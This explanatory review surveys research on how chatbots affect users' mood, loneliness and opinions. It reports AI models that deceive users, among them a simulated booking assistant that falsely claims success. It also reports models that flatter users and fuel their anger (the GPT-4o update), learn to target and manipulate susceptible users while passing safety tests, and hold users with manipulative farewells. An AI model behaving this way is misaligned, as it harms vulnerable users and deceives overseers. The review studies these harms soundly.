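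A trial at the University of British Columbia compared chatting with an AI to texting a person. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Students who talked to Sam felt less negative afterward than those who wrote in the journal, but their loneliness fell no more. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. Cabinets of Wisdom's *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent with a fellow student and about 2 percent with either Sam or the journal.

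With roughly 99 students per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 SD, so Sam could have had a small benefit that the trial missed. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth probably doesn't explain the result. Li suggests that students who talked to Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student may also become a friend, which would change a person's life more than an hour of better mood would.

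Software designed to improve wellbeing may do slightly better than a general companion. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with an AI wellbeing app. The app also had very small effects on calm and on a measure of feeling well (standardized coefficients of 0.04 each), and no effect on feeling energetic.

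A chatbot could take on a growing role in someone's emotional life even if it improves their mood only briefly. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues found a similar shift toward AI and away from humans in data from the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial, but only when the conversations turned personal.

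The same experiments suggest that trials may understate the benefit for people who seek out a chatbot. Only participants who had wanted to talk to an AI rated its support above a stranger's. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

### Covert and open persuasion

Chatbots can move opinions further than any of these trials moved mood, at least when they argue openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomized them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for eight weeks whenever the subject fitted the conversation.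 The second group kept the ordinary chatbot. The third also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| Treatment | Shift on a scale of three questions | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

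Covert argument had a weak effect partly because it was rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. But rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, because Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 SD. The covert passages about basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

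Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. People in the open group answered the questions right after their conversation, while most people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10 SD. This estimate is only suggestive, because people's own behavior determined who had such an opening.

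Changes in opinion seem to last much longer than changes in mood. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favorably or evenly. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 97.6 percent of it remained from one day to the next. In the carry-over model, a small daily push would then build up to about 40 times its size, compared with twice its size for mood if half of each change carried over to the next day. The covert group was pushed far less often, averaging two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, and its weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

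One reason for the difference may be that few people think about basic income from week to week, so little happens to change their minds back, whereas mood changes with sleep, quarrels and good news. People can also adopt a new argument and keep it, but a friendly reply gives them less to retain.

A chatbot has far more opportunities to influence mood, however, because any reply can be warm, cold or flattering, while an argument about basic income has to fit the conversation. The weakness of covert argument is therefore poor evidence that covert attempts to change mood would fail. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which is a closer test, changing the chatbot's tone in every conversation still moved mood by only a few points out of 100.

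Users might also notice that they are being steered. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and less inclined to keep using it (0.11 SD), although they sent about as many messages during the trial. Users might object less if a chatbot cheered them up and more if it made them miserable.

A conversation may improve mood for longer if it changes what a person believes about their situation. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 in the control group, a difference of 0.26 SD. About three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the researchers call this follow-up exploratory. The remaining benefit is still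 larger than any effect on emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found after twenty conversations with a friendlier chatbot.

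## Assistants trained on users' approval or engagement

In the trials of everyday chatbots, researchers chose how the chatbot behaved and kept it that way for weeks. A company can instead record which replies people like, or which conversations bring them back, and train the model to produce more of the same. This creates a closed loop that optimizes for approval or engagement. Any change in users' mood is a side effect, as it is with feeds ranked for engagement.

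### From a heart emoji to a trained model

Meta tried this with its own chatbot, whose users can attach a heart emoji to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first used a million past replies to train a reward model, which predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. The researchers also trained the chatbot on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied only the weight on hearts between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

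| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give a heart to a friendly farewell. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Approval and engagement can therefore conflict, since a company that rewarded long conversations would not want its chatbot to keep saying goodbye.

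Return visits are harder to use as a reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by their predicted effect on return visits raised the predicted return rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A visit days later contains little information about which of four replies was best. Choosing the replies that users were most likely to agree with raised the predicted rate by 1.5 points, almost as much as the company's mix of 26 signals.

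A company that cares only about return visits could therefore end up with a sycophantic model, which agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In the simulations, rewarding agreement also made users write shorter messages and disclose less. Rewarding long messages from users led to more distress and rumination.

Zhu and colleagues trained a new version of Ash on the mix of signals and tested it for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. After a week, the share of users who returned was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the old version, or one more person in 38. Users' messages also expressed more positive feelings, insight and agreement. But they did not measure depression, because questionnaires burden users and many drop out. The test therefore can't show whether people felt better when they weren't using the app.

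### Training on everyone and adapting to one person

Training on users' approval or engagement changes a single model that everybody uses. To adapt to one person, software typically stores notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input. This doesn't change the model, and the notes may not record which replies that person liked.

Hearts are far too rare to train a separate model for each user. Meta's users gave one to about 0.1 percent of replies. A company would need about 228,000 replies in each of two styles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one style earns 28 percent more hearts than the other. At ten replies a day, one person would take 125 years to provide that much data, while a million people would take about an hour.

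Training and memory can also work together. If the training conversations contain personal details, the model can learn from millions of people what pleases each type of user. It then only has to recognize a new user's type, which may take a few messages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model aimed to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

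OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Because OpenAI released the changes together, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

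Automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, but none of those that could influence the release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but this trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had used as a reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were positive.

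By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch.

The incident is good evidence that training a widely used assistant partly on users' approval can make it reinforce anger and other negative emotions. It provides little evidence of how much users' moods changed, because OpenAI published no measurements of mood and most people had the new version for only a few days.

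### Training that singles out susceptible users

Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a worse possibility in simulation, that a model would treat most users well and manipulate the few who reward manipulation. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. After each round, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.

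In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to take drugs, steal or become violent. When all users approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information. It encouraged only them and gave the others appropriate advice. Describing the susceptible users as gullible made them easy to recognize, but the model also learned to target them without that description.

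Such a model is hard to detect. After training with 2 percent of users susceptible, it scored the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. Reading real conversations would not be reliable either, since a reviewer who read 100 at random would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98¹⁰⁰).

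The researchers' remedies worked only partly. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when ordinary safety training made up 75 percent of the data, but it did better on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips.

These experiments show that models can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but they don't show how many real users would reward harmful replies. The simulated users approved of harmful advice because the researchers had designed them to. The models are also small by today's standards.

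Later work with real users found milder changes, such as the cheerful tone and early goodbyes at Meta. But the published results would probably not reveal targeting of particular users, because Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of user, and Zhu and colleagues reported averages. A company could look for targeting by having outside reviewers judge whether the replies that a small group of users approve of most are harmful.

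### Messages that delay a goodbye

Companion apps can increase engagement more directly by responding to a goodbye with a reason to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app.

Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 374 of 1,000 goodbyes. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Most often, the apps suggested that the user was leaving too soon. They also claimed to need the user, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never responded manipulatively, so the tactics are avoidable. The audit can't show whether the companies wrote them deliberately,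 rewarded them in training or failed to remove them.

To measure their effect, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomized the companion's answer, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes.

| Companion's answer | Further messages sent | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
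| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The hint raised the number of messages by 1.3 SD, a far larger effect than any everyday chatbot has had on mood. Behavior at a single moment is evidently easier to steer than mood. But the hint kept people chatting for only 82 seconds longer.

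Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity after the hint and to anger after all five tactics, but not to enjoyment, although the researchers did not randomize these feelings. In a sample of people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An algorithm that measures success by the number of messages would still score these conversations as successful.

Farewells that prolong a session may reduce long-term use. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app, especially if the companion seemed needy or coercive. They measured intentions, not whether people came back the next day. A company that judged a tactic by session length could therefore keep one that drives users away.

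### Rare severe harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that these rates amounted to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively.

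The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the users counted would have been in the same state without it, and some may have received useful help. The rates are also uncertain, because a detector for something rare raises many false alarms. If 0.05 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector found 80 percent of them but also flagged 0.03 percent of everyone else, it would flag 0.07 percent of users, and about three in seven of those would be false alarms.

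Lawsuits allege individual harms that these rates don't capture. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to gain users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports allegations that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves and sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

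No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them. All of the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states say it is far from clear that ChatGPT is now safer. Even if every allegation is true, lawsuits describe the worst cases, so they can't show how common such harm is or how often a conversation prevented it.

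### Why an average can hide severe harm

A trial can show no average effect even if a chatbot does serious harm to many people. If a chatbot worsens the mood of a share q of its users by h SD and doesn't affect anyone else, the average effect is q × h. The table applies this to 800 million users. The first two rows use OpenAI's rates to show the scale, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed those people.

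| Share harmed | Harm to each person | Average effect | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 2 SD | 0.0014 SD | 560,000 |
| 0.15% | 2 SD | 0.003 SD | 1.2 million |
| 1% | 1 SD | 0.01 SD | 8 million |
| 5% | 1 SD | 0.05 SD | 40 million |

Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots had a margin of error of 0.05 SD for emotional health, and only the harm in the last row would reach it. A trial would need about 3.5 million people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.003 SD. The 28-day ChatGPT trial had 981 participants. If 0.15 percent of users were susceptible to severe harm, there is a 23 percent chance that the trial included no susceptible users. It may also have attracted healthier people than ordinary ChatGPT users.

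Researchers can detect harm much better by counting severe cases than by averaging everyone's mood. If one version of an assistant doubled the share of users who develop signs of psychosis or mania during the test, from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, a company would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase with about 34,000 users per version. That is about five times as many as in the test of Ash, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit them. False alarms would increase the number needed, and clinicians would have to check the flagged conversations.

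### What developers optimize and which safeguards they have tested

Developers' own accounts suggest that user approval is still only one of several rewards. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said that it also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published rules for model behavior. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, rewards return visits along with signs of progress in therapy, such as a user reporting an insight or acting on a plan. Neither company says it uses measurements of mood or symptoms as a reward. The weight given to each reward matters as much as the choice of rewards, since OpenAI had several others in place when its update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

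In October 2025, OpenAI reported tests of a new version of GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians to define and improve the model's replies in sensitive conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Experts' ratings: fall compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: acceptable replies before and after |
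|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated tests deliberately used difficult cases, so a failure rate of 8 percent doesn't mean that 8 percent of ordinary replies are bad. Experts disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the replies they rated. All of these tests measured only what the model wrote, not whether users became less suicidal, less deluded or less isolated.

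Long conversations are a particular concern because a delusion or a suicide plan can develop over many messages. OpenAI estimates that its newer models stay over 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations. It later added safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another. In internal testing of everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without these summaries, so the safeguard seems to have little effect on users' approval.

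Fortune reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in the version of ChatGPT for teenagers didn't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

### Do the health trials limit what these systems can do?

Health apps have small effects partly because of weak sensing, slow learning and habituation. These limits apply to assistants to different degrees, so the apps' small effects may not show how far an assistant can move someone's mood.

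Weak sensing is a serious obstacle only for a system that aims to control mood. An assistant trained on approval can change mood as a side effect without estimating it, because its training requires only data on which replies people like. Even an assistant designed to control mood would have better information than a wristband provides, since diary entries roughly doubled the correlation between the software's estimates and people's moods.

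Slow learning limits an algorithm that starts afresh with each person. It is much less of an obstacle for a model trained on millions of people, as shown by the simulated therapy chatbot, which targeted users it had not encountered before. Such a model could still be slow to learn about someone unlike anyone in its training data.

Habituation is a better reason to expect small effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm chatbots lost more than half of their advantage in engagement over the course of twenty conversations. But the trial changed only the chatbot's manner, and people may get used to a friendly tone more readily than to a chatbot that keeps supplying new evidence for something they fear.

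Health apps are also at a disadvantage because their users have to do something, while an assistant's flattering or upsetting reply takes effect as soon as someone reads it. In the example at the start, an exercise reached only about one stressful episode in five. If a reply were as strong as an exercise and reached every episode, its total effect would be almost five times as large.

Frequent use could increase the effect further. By the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm and cold chatbots left people's moods about 0.11 SD apart after each conversation. If a tenth of that difference remained a day later, five conversations a day would keep average moods about 0.24 SD apart (5 × 0.11/ln 10). This assumes each conversation has its full effect. Nobody has tested such heavy use in a randomized trial.

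Health researchers only try to help, so their trials don't show how far an algorithm could worsen someone's mood. Most people feel fairly well, which leaves their mood more room to fall than to rise. The interns' average weekly mood of 7.21 was 2.0 SD below the top of the scale and 4.3 SD above the bottom. But a large fall is not necessarily easy to cause. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, adding hostile posts raised anger only as much as hiding them lowered it. People can also leave an app that upsets them. The upper limit on deliberate harm remains unknown, because ethics committees would rightly stop a trial designed to make people as miserable as possible.

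Laboratory games provide some evidence about loops that work against people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*) trained a model to imitate people's choices, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against that model, and then let the adversary play against new people.

In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the adversary decided in advance which choices would earn a reward. It tried to make people prefer one square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to place rewards on the other square when people were unlikely to choose it. People chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

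In a second task, people had to press a key for most shapes but hold back for a few. The adversary changed only the order of the shapes, without seeing how each person responded. People made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 among people who saw the shapes in random order. In a third game, adversaries acted as the partner who decided how much of people's investments to return. One learned to build trust and then exploit it, while another with a different goal learned to make the players' earnings more equal. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, has since proposed a way to audit reward schedules for this kind of steering.

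The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues show that a system can learn from some people's data how to steer others, and that the same method can serve a harmful or a fair goal. They also show that the results depend on the model of human behavior used in training. In simulation, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got a model of human players to choose the target only 58 percent of the time. The experiments did not measure mood, and a choice between two squares matters much less to people than their beliefs or relationships.

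The chatbot trials give the best limit on an assistant's effect on an ordinary adult who talks to it for a few minutes a day. A month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one changed average emotional health by at most about 0.05 SD. The limit is much looser for people who use an assistant for hours, and it doesn't cover deliberate attempts to do harm.

It also doesn't cover harm that works through a person's decisions. The effect of a breathing exercise on mood soon fades. But if an assistant agrees with someone's plan to stop taking medication or cut off a close friend, the consequences can last for months, even though the conversation itself may barely change their mood that day.
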